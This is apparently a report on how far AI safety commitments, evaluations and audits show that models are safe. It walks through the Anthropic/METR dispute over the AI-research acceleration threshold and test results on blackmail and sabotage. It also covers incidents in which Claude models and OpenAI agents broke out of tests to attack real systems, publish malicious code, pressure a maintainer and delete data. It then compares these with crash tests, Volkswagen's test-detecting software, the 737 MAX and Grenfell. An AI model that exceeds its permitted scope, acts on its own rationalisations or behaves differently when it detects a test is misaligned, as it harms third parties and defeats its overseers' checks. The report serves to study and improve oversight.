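The August statement also used a slightly different comparison from the one in the policy. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what the speed would have been without AI. The policy's threshold compares progress with an earlier period. Suppose that a larger staff alone would have raised the pace to 1.3 times the old rate, and that AI makes the larger staff 1.6 times as fast. Progress would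 then run at about 2.1 times the old rate, even though AI had not doubled the speed of research. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how much of the increase the policy requires to come from AI.

### METR's verdict and Anthropic's announcement

On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

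The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered the situation three months later. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave the evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers between August 12 and October 29. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarised this as development being around twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

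Part of the estimate came from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. The evaluators got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when they used other assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A technical choice like this is therefore enough to put the company on either side of its own threshold.

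Whether Anthropic had reached the threshold also depends on how AI's contribution is counted. METR subjectively estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up in October. If progress is running at twice the old rate, AI's contribution alone would have raised it to 1.8 times that rate. Anthropic would then fall short of the threshold if only AI's share counts, but would have reached it if AI need only be a plausible main cause of the doubling. The second reading seems closer to the policy as Cotra describes it. Cotra judged that the company had already crossed the threshold, but had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version.

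*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed within days across its publications. In an amended prospectus filed on November 2, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, stated that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a second amendment on November 10, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

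Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be true, because the system card describes a single model and the filing describes where the company's research is going. The words "observe or expect" make this possible. They also make the threshold stricter than one based on observation alone, since the company cannot wait for proof. But an expectation has no obvious date, and benchmark results can't establish one. If Anthropic could reasonably have expected the doubling in July, its announcement was nearly four months late.

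### A possible breach with low risk

Anthropic's policy allows for the company crossing a threshold. The company would breach the policy only by failing to recognise the crossing or failing to do what the policy then requires. METR concluded only that an earlier crossing was plausible. But if the company had crossed the threshold by July, its August statement was wrong, and any duties that depended on the crossing began earlier than the company acknowledged.

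Even then, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. This is the reverse of the hospital case, where the developer kept its promise and patients died. The two judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before a model becomes dangerous. If a company sets the threshold with a good margin, many safe models will cross it, so crossing it is weak evidence that any one of them is dangerous. A court that treated every missed crossing as proof of an unsafe model would also encourage companies to set their thresholds dangerously high.

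The episode is better evidence about how the company handles a close call. To its credit, Anthropic told METR about its private doubts, allowed METR to publish a conclusion less favourable than its own, and announced the crossing five days later. But in August the public learned only that the figure was below two. One close call cannot show whether a company habitually decides them in its own favour. Several decided that way would be more worrying, even if every model involved turned out to be harmless.

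Outsiders can also do little to check METR's judgment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but thinks Congress should want to see the full report.

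Anthropic's reason for not publishing the evidence is hard to dismiss, although it suits the company commercially. If the evidence would help other laboratories accelerate, publishing it could increase the risk that the threshold is meant to warn about. In that case, full publication is not the solution, and the question is what a reviewer with confidential access would need to examine.

### What an auditor would have to see

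METR's recent work for Anthropic shows that the terms of access can vary greatly, even between the same two organisations in one autumn. METR (2026) gave a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight, while the November work was much more extensive.

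| Review | What the evaluators worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September (METR) | Mainly company information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview; also ten business days of access to the model for a few tests | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment section, October (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Only the internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes |
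| Research acceleration, November (METR) | Internal data on training and unreleased models, and staff interviews, but no direct use of those models | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

All three count as outside scrutiny, and a company could truthfully cite any of them in its defence, but they would deserve very different weight. A company that had the power to edit did not necessarily misuse it, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions. But a reader who knows only that "an independent evaluator reviewed the model" has little basis for deciding how much weight to give the review.

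*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common scale for such differences, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more widely. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Even a very good audit today therefore has to assume that the company is not deceiving the auditor in some important way.

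Under the proposal, auditors would have secure access to much more than the model, including training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes and other governance records, and staff. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from one part of it. Anthropic's contractor conversations illustrate the danger. An auditor could have tested the biological-weapon filters and accurately reported that they worked well, without discovering that they were missing from part of the traffic. To find the gap, someone had to compare every route into the model with the routes on which the filters ran.

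To check the acceleration threshold, an auditor would have needed different records: the company's dated estimates, its reasons for choosing one earlier period over another, and the drafts in which "just below two" became "not yet by a factor of 2". The date when staff gained access to each unreleased model would also help. Brinsa considers that date one of the most useful in METR's assessment, because a model can speed up research before the public knows about it.

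An audit also goes out of date. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and users change what they do with them, so Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate finding could become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they occurred, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. Automatic monitoring might have caught the missing filters in days. Without these measures, a developer sued over an accident in June might rely on a favourable audit from January, even if it had altered the model twice in between.

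An auditor's independence depends largely on who chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. They also suggest a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. The White House accord has no comparable protection, since each signatory picks its own auditor.

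Finally, auditors would need to choose some of the tests themselves. Brundage and colleagues want them to verify a company's claims and also to judge its practices against regulations and the industry's best practice. Both matter. In the earlier worked example, a model that met the easy commitment had about an 83% chance of being safe. If the developers were honest, an audit that only confirmed they had taken the promised steps would leave that figure unchanged. If the auditors' own tests rejected half of the unsafe models and none of the safe ones, the figure would rise to about 90%. After a serious accident, the chance that the model had been safe would be about 49% instead of 32%. These increases would come from the auditors' tests rather than the company's promise.

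Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and would probably gain from a larger market for audits. One of the more sceptical views also comes from within METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verification and auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

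This objection is much stronger against claims about a model's intentions than against claims about a company's conduct. An auditor with the right access can already establish whether a filter ran on all traffic, whether staff carried out a promised test before release, and what the company privately believed when it made a public statement. Such findings could be substantial evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. They would be much weaker evidence that a model will stay within its permissions in a hospital's database, because auditors have no reliable test for that either.

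## Experiments and incidents with models that had been tested

Developers test whether their models overstep, usually by putting a model in an invented situation and counting how often it misbehaves. A good score is strong evidence of alignment only if models that score well in the test also behave well outside it.

Training can make a model's test results a less reliable sign of its safety. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown in a fictional scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Its main tests gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 22% of the time.

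The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. The researchers then got much the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

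The last two versions did about equally well on these tests. But Anthropic also ran an automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the version trained to give advice had the best overall result.

The test scores alone could not have shown which version was better aligned, and both versions would have met a promise to keep the rate below 2%. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases like the test, because this makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A company can do this in good faith, since the obvious remedy for a model that resorts to blackmail is to train it on examples of an AI refusing to blackmail.

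Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained partly in this way. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Outside tests can be just as narrow. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reported finding no research sabotage by Sonnet 4.5 or two other Claude models. That finding may well be correct, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

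A score is more trustworthy if the training material was unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, so the effects may differ in its strongest ones. Still, a developer could make its scores much more informative by disclosing whether it had trained on cases similar to those in the test.

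### Replaying a real attack

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get in by attacking a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the attempt failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

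Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If that mistake alone caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person. They ran 225 continuations for each model,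 25 at each of nine levels of added information.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was the worst case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a test that asks a model to judge an action is poor evidence of whether the model will take it.

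### Different tests, different scores

AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where they could attack an outsider but were not permitted to. Anthropic built similar simulations after its own incidents. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Delivered malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Tried to leave its test environment (Anthropic) | Attacked a simulated Hugging Face (Anthropic) |
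|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The two hacking tests do not contradict each other. AISI's figure covers only the final step of an attack, while Anthropic counted several kinds of harmful action, including faking an identity, and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke them. But a developer that promised a rate below 5% could pass with Opus 5 on one test and fail badly on the other. The last column is more troubling because Mythos 5 got a perfect score on a simulated cyberattack even though it had attacked real systems. That test could detect misbehaviour, since a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed scoring carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

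Models can get identical scores for different reasons. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 delivered malicious code in AISI's scenarios. Opus 5.5's written reasons for stopping mainly concerned scope or harm, while GPT-5.5's mainly concerned practical obstacles. A model that stops because of obstacles may go further once it can overcome them. GPT-5.5 also often continued the attack in the replay, which began partway through it.

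The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the test much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and when asked afterwards, it identified the test 45% of the time. Because these rates were higher in the newer models, Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

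A score can also be too pessimistic if the model suspects that the test isn't real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of them it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might act differently if it believed the results were real. The figure therefore calls for caution, but it shouldn't be ignored, because Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real.

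UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI ran these scenarios before the model's public release. AISI turned off filters designed to block this kind of activity, so the result does not show what the released product would do. But it does illustrate a limit of promises to test. Unless a commitment states which score would delay a release, a developer can get a bad result and still release the model without breaking the commitment.

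### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that released models carry. Anthropic counts seven runs across the four cases, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

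In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company of almost the same name, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it recognised that the system was real. It continued in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried repeatedly to abandon an impossible exercise, but another configuration error kept it from doing so. The model then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

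Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. They had found milder versions of the same behaviour, such as searching for other users' credentials. But Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

The audits had also found weak evidence of a problem specific to Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation, and it scored about as well as an earlier model. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the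 model's unusual misalignment.

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework took effect only in July 2026, so an earlier version must have applied to the Opus 4.6 case in January. The framework mostly requires the company to report on risk, and having to assess the risks of unreleased models is different from having to keep a test off the internet. Anthropic attributes the incidents to the configuration error and to misaligned behaviour, neither of which would in itself breach a duty to report. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases, with access to transcripts and staff. Nobody has yet established that Anthropic broke its framework, but that does not show that it complied.

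Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. A company's first account of whether its own model was at fault therefore deserves some caution, even when the company is open about what happened.

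### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026, when agents running on its experimental models reached the internet from a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting in coordination. OpenAI has maintained that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

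OpenAI has a published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, but the attorney general's allegations, which are not court findings, refer to "its own internal policies" and to assurances that experimental tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. An internal policy that outsiders cannot read is not a published commitment. The assurances are closer to one because OpenAI made them to the public. If the allegations are right, OpenAI broke those assurances, but it may still have followed its framework.

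The complaint also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its released models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments. Researchers may have good reason to do this, since they cannot measure a dangerous ability if a filter blocks it. But promises about released products would not cover models used in such experiments. OpenAI has since published a technical report on the attack and, by late September, had also published notices about two further incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues list all of these documents.

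### Commitments and harm

The table sets these cases beside AISI's July test and the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

| Case | Commitment | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Public assurances broken, if California's allegations are right; compliance with the framework not established | Attack on a real company lasting about two and a half days |
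| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | No breach established; duties mainly concern reporting | Malicious package on 15 systems; entry to a company's database |
| Opus 4.7 | No breach established | User data copied and records deleted at a real company |
| Anthropic's research model | No breach established | Entry to an outside system |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | No breach established; an earlier version of the policy applied | Entry to a third party's machine; personal information read |
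| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Silent: Anthropic's framework did not bind AISI, which set up the test | None known; the attack failed |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Possibly broken, if its models had crossed the threshold by July | None linked to it |

Most of the cases in the table became public because a model had attacked somebody. A developer whose models harmed nobody had nothing to disclose, whether it kept every commitment or skipped half its tests. The table therefore cannot show how often compliant and non-compliant developers do serious harm, that breaking commitments causes harm, or that keeping them fails to prevent it. It includes only a few of the harmful cases, and for most of those it is uncertain whether the developer complied.

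The available totals do not show how often a compliant model does harm. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which comprised six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That is about one run in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. But in many of Anthropic's runs, the model may have had no reason to leave the exercise, while AISI's test gave it a hard task and open access to the internet. Calculating a rate from the 80 or more losses of control at OpenAI would require knowing how many tests it ran and what it counted as a loss of control.

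Developers also find more incidents when they search more. Anthropic missed the Opus 4.6 case in its first search. It later screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It has since introduced monitors that stop a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In trials on the old transcripts, these monitors reliably caught the behaviour. One of the monitors described in the August risk report would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic has also set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests and has strengthened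 its monitoring.

These measures would help even if the models were no better aligned. They would also make good commitments, because an auditor could check them. In these cases, a promise to isolate the tests would probably have prevented more harm than a promise to run more alignment tests.

Anthropic has also added the kind of exercise that its audits lacked to its pre-release tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 already showed much less of the biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5. This is fairly good evidence of better alignment, because Anthropic was not tracking the behaviour closely when it trained them and so could hardly have been training them to pass a test for it. Future scores may be harder to trust, because Anthropic is expanding its alignment training, which can include giving the model deliberately impossible tasks and rewarding it for stopping. That may well make its models safer, but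 it is also close to what the new test measures. If the next model gets a perfect score, outsiders will need to know how closely its training resembled the test and how it did on quite different exercises.

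## Products that met the standard in other industries

Researchers can check how well crash tests predict safety on the road because the US government records every fatal crash on public roads. The best-studied tests are those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

### Crash tests and deaths on the road

IIHS began crash-testing cars in 1995 to push carmakers beyond what federal standards required. It rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its original "moderate overlap" test, the car hits a barrier at 40 mph with 40% of its front end. This resembles a head-on collision between two cars that are not quite lined up.

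*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) tested whether the ratings predicted deaths by comparing the drivers in fatal two-vehicle collisions. Because both drivers were in the same collision, this avoids comparing a reckless driver's crash with a cautious driver's. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) examined a later test, "small overlap", in which only a quarter of the front end hits the barrier. It divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, then adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. The table also includes a more recent figure from IIHS's *About our tests* and a 2011 study of side crashes by Teoh and Lund.

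| Test | Crashes compared | Driver of a good-rated car, against a poor-rated one |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | Head-on, between rated cars (Farmer) | Odds of death 74% lower (plausible range 28% to 91%) |
| Moderate overlap | Head-on, between similar cars, over 14 years (IIHS) | 46% less likely to die |
| Moderate overlap | All two-vehicle crashes between similar cars (Farmer) | Odds of death 34% lower, but possibly by chance |
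| Side | Side crashes (Teoh and Lund) | Risk of death 70% lower |
| Small overlap, driver's side | All frontal crashes (Teoh and Monfort) | 12% less likely to die |

The ratings predict best in crashes that resemble the test. The 12% figure is low partly because it covers every kind of frontal crash, since federal data do not identify small-overlap crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) suggests that the effect is likely much larger in the crashes the test was designed for. If small-overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths in poor-rated cars, and a good rating made no difference in other crashes, it would cut small-overlap deaths by about 48%.

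Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that improvements made in response to the tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They calculated how much lower the death rate was in good-rated cars than in all other rated cars, then how many people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. For example, if good-rated cars have half the death rate of the others and their share has risen from 10% to 90%, a year with 1,000 deaths would have had about 1,727 had the share stayed at 10%. The improvement would therefore have saved about 727 lives that year.

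Some of the credit may belong to federal rules and government ratings, which were improving cars in the same years. To limit this problem, Schumacher and colleagues compared only cars with frontal airbags and, from the years when the relevant rules appeared, side airbags and stability control. They also counted belted and unbelted people separately, because people in worse-rated cars wore seat belts less often. They did not adjust for the driver's age or the car's weight, and IIHS is judging its own programme. Still, the pattern is similar across several studies, and the death counts come from government records.

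For roof strength, at least, a good IIHS rating also requires much more than the law does. The federal rule, updated in 2009, set a level that IIHS would have rated at the low end of marginal.

### A new test for cars that had passed the old one

By 2012 almost every new car had a good moderate-overlap rating, so the rating did little to distinguish safer cars. People were still dying in cars with good ratings. IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* (2019) describes a 2009 study of such cars, which found that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats involved only a small part of the front end. A crash at the corner bypasses most of the structure that absorbs the impact, so IIHS introduced the small-overlap test.

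The first 11 cars were midsize luxury and near-luxury models. Claims Journal (2012) reported that two earned good ratings, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. IIHS's *2013 BMW 3 series* rates that car good in the moderate-overlap, side and roof tests but only marginal in the new test. The BMW was as safe as before, but the new test covered a kind of crash that the older tests had not.

Carmakers had a commercial reason to respond. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash* (Cicchino, 2012) found that dealers sold 41% more Volvo S60s, one of the two good-rated cars, in the week after the announcement than in the week before. But the week before had been slow, and sales rose only about 16% compared with the second week before the announcement. By 2016, thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then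 earned a good rating.

Some of the improvements protected the driver more than the front passenger. In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings in the driver-side test. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal, and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure intruded up to 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. Two others looked symmetrical, but IIHS thought their makers had probably reinforced only the driver's side, with thicker or different material.

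IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, and doing so was reasonable because every car has a driver. They had not cheated, but a buyer would have been wrong to assume that a "good" rating covered the whole front seat. Anthropic's training against blackmail was uneven in much the same way.

A safety test can expose a real weakness even if its results predict few deaths. IIHS began testing the passenger's side in 2017, and Schumacher and colleagues credit that test with saving fewer than 200 lives so far. They found that the death rate for belted people was only 3% lower in good-rated cars.

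### Volkswagen's diesel engines

American regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed driving cycle. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains how about 590,000 diesel cars from the 2009 to 2016 model years passed. Their software detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only while it lasted. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health.

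Engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, by fitting them with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). Two of the cars were below the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*). WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third car met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on hilly rural roads.

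Some difference between laboratory and road emissions is normal. Carder said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that the team would not be surprised by a three- or fourfold gap over a whole trip. The two Volkswagens far exceeded that. Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed the problem, no matter how often regulators did it or how independent the laboratory was.

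Volkswagen's cars only appeared to comply, because the software was illegal. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. But ICCT (2015) treats the scandal as an extreme example of a wider problem, in which carmakers used legal loopholes to satisfy the letter of the rules while disregarding their purpose. The resulting pollution can harm people whether or not the carmaker broke the law.

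### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

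The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate work like this because manufacturers employ so many of the specialists. The system had a very good record. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), written by a panel that included officials from nine other aviation authorities, reports a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

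The panel concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved. The FAA was not adequately involved with MCAS, and it knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was sufficient. Some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited experience of important technical features. The panel also heard that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA faced undue pressure.

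*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives a harsher account. In 2016, one of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not report them to the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. Boeing also had simulator data showing that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, which the pilot judged "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share this result, and no rule required it to do so.

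*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But that process did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were adequately independent, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

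It is less clear whether the aircraft met every rule. The international panel found the documents so fragmented that it had difficulty telling whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance, and it recommended that the FAA recheck three requirements. Boeing had also made MCAS much more aggressive during development without consistently updating its safety assessments to match. Because the MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, the rules required a review of the changed parts and whatever they affected, but not of every interaction across the whole aircraft.

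The panel concluded that complying with every rule does not guarantee safety, because rules cannot anticipate every way in which complex systems interact. That is easier to defend than the House report's claim that two crashes of a "compliant airplane" are clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. Certified airliners crash so rarely that this claim is too sweeping. An FAA certificate was strong evidence of safety for most airliners, but much weaker evidence for new software that the FAA did not understand.

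### Grenfell Tower's cladding

Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, burned on June 14, 2017, and 72 people died. The fire spread up the outside through cladding panels with a core of polyethylene, a highly flammable plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. A public inquiry examined how such panels had come into use on tall buildings and published its final report in September 2024.

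English building regulations required outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. Government guidance on meeting that requirement accepted a Class 0 rating for the outer surface of tall buildings. Laboratories awarded this rating after burning small samples to measure how flames crossed the surface and how much heat the material gave off. These tests could not show how a whole wall of panels, insulation and air gaps would burn.

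The government had reason to know this from 2001, when panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in a large-scale test it had commissioned. The inquiry found that the government did not publish the result or remove Class 0 from the guidance. In 2013, after six people had died in a fire at another London tower block, a coroner recommended a review of the guidance. The government had not completed the review when Grenfell burned.

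Manufacturers exploited these weaknesses. The inquiry found that Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed test results showing that they performed much worse when folded into box-shaped cassettes, as they were at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had passed a large-scale test by adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, then omitted them from its description of the test. The inquiry also criticised BRE, the private company that ran many of the tests, for sometimes putting its customers' wishes ahead of rigour and public safety.

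The tower did not comply with the law. The inquiry had already concluded in 2019 that the tower's walls failed the requirement to resist fire. Many in the industry had relied on the guidance and treated it as if it were the requirement.

### What made compliance informative

IIHS's ratings are good evidence because they met conditions that the other standards only partly met. Researchers compared the ratings with death counts. IIHS added new tests once cars did well on the old ones, and it did not depend on carmakers for its income. A car's structure also cannot detect whether a crash is a test. Four cases cannot prove that all of these conditions are necessary, especially since three are famous because something went wrong. But in each of those three, it is clear how a missing condition let a dangerous product through.

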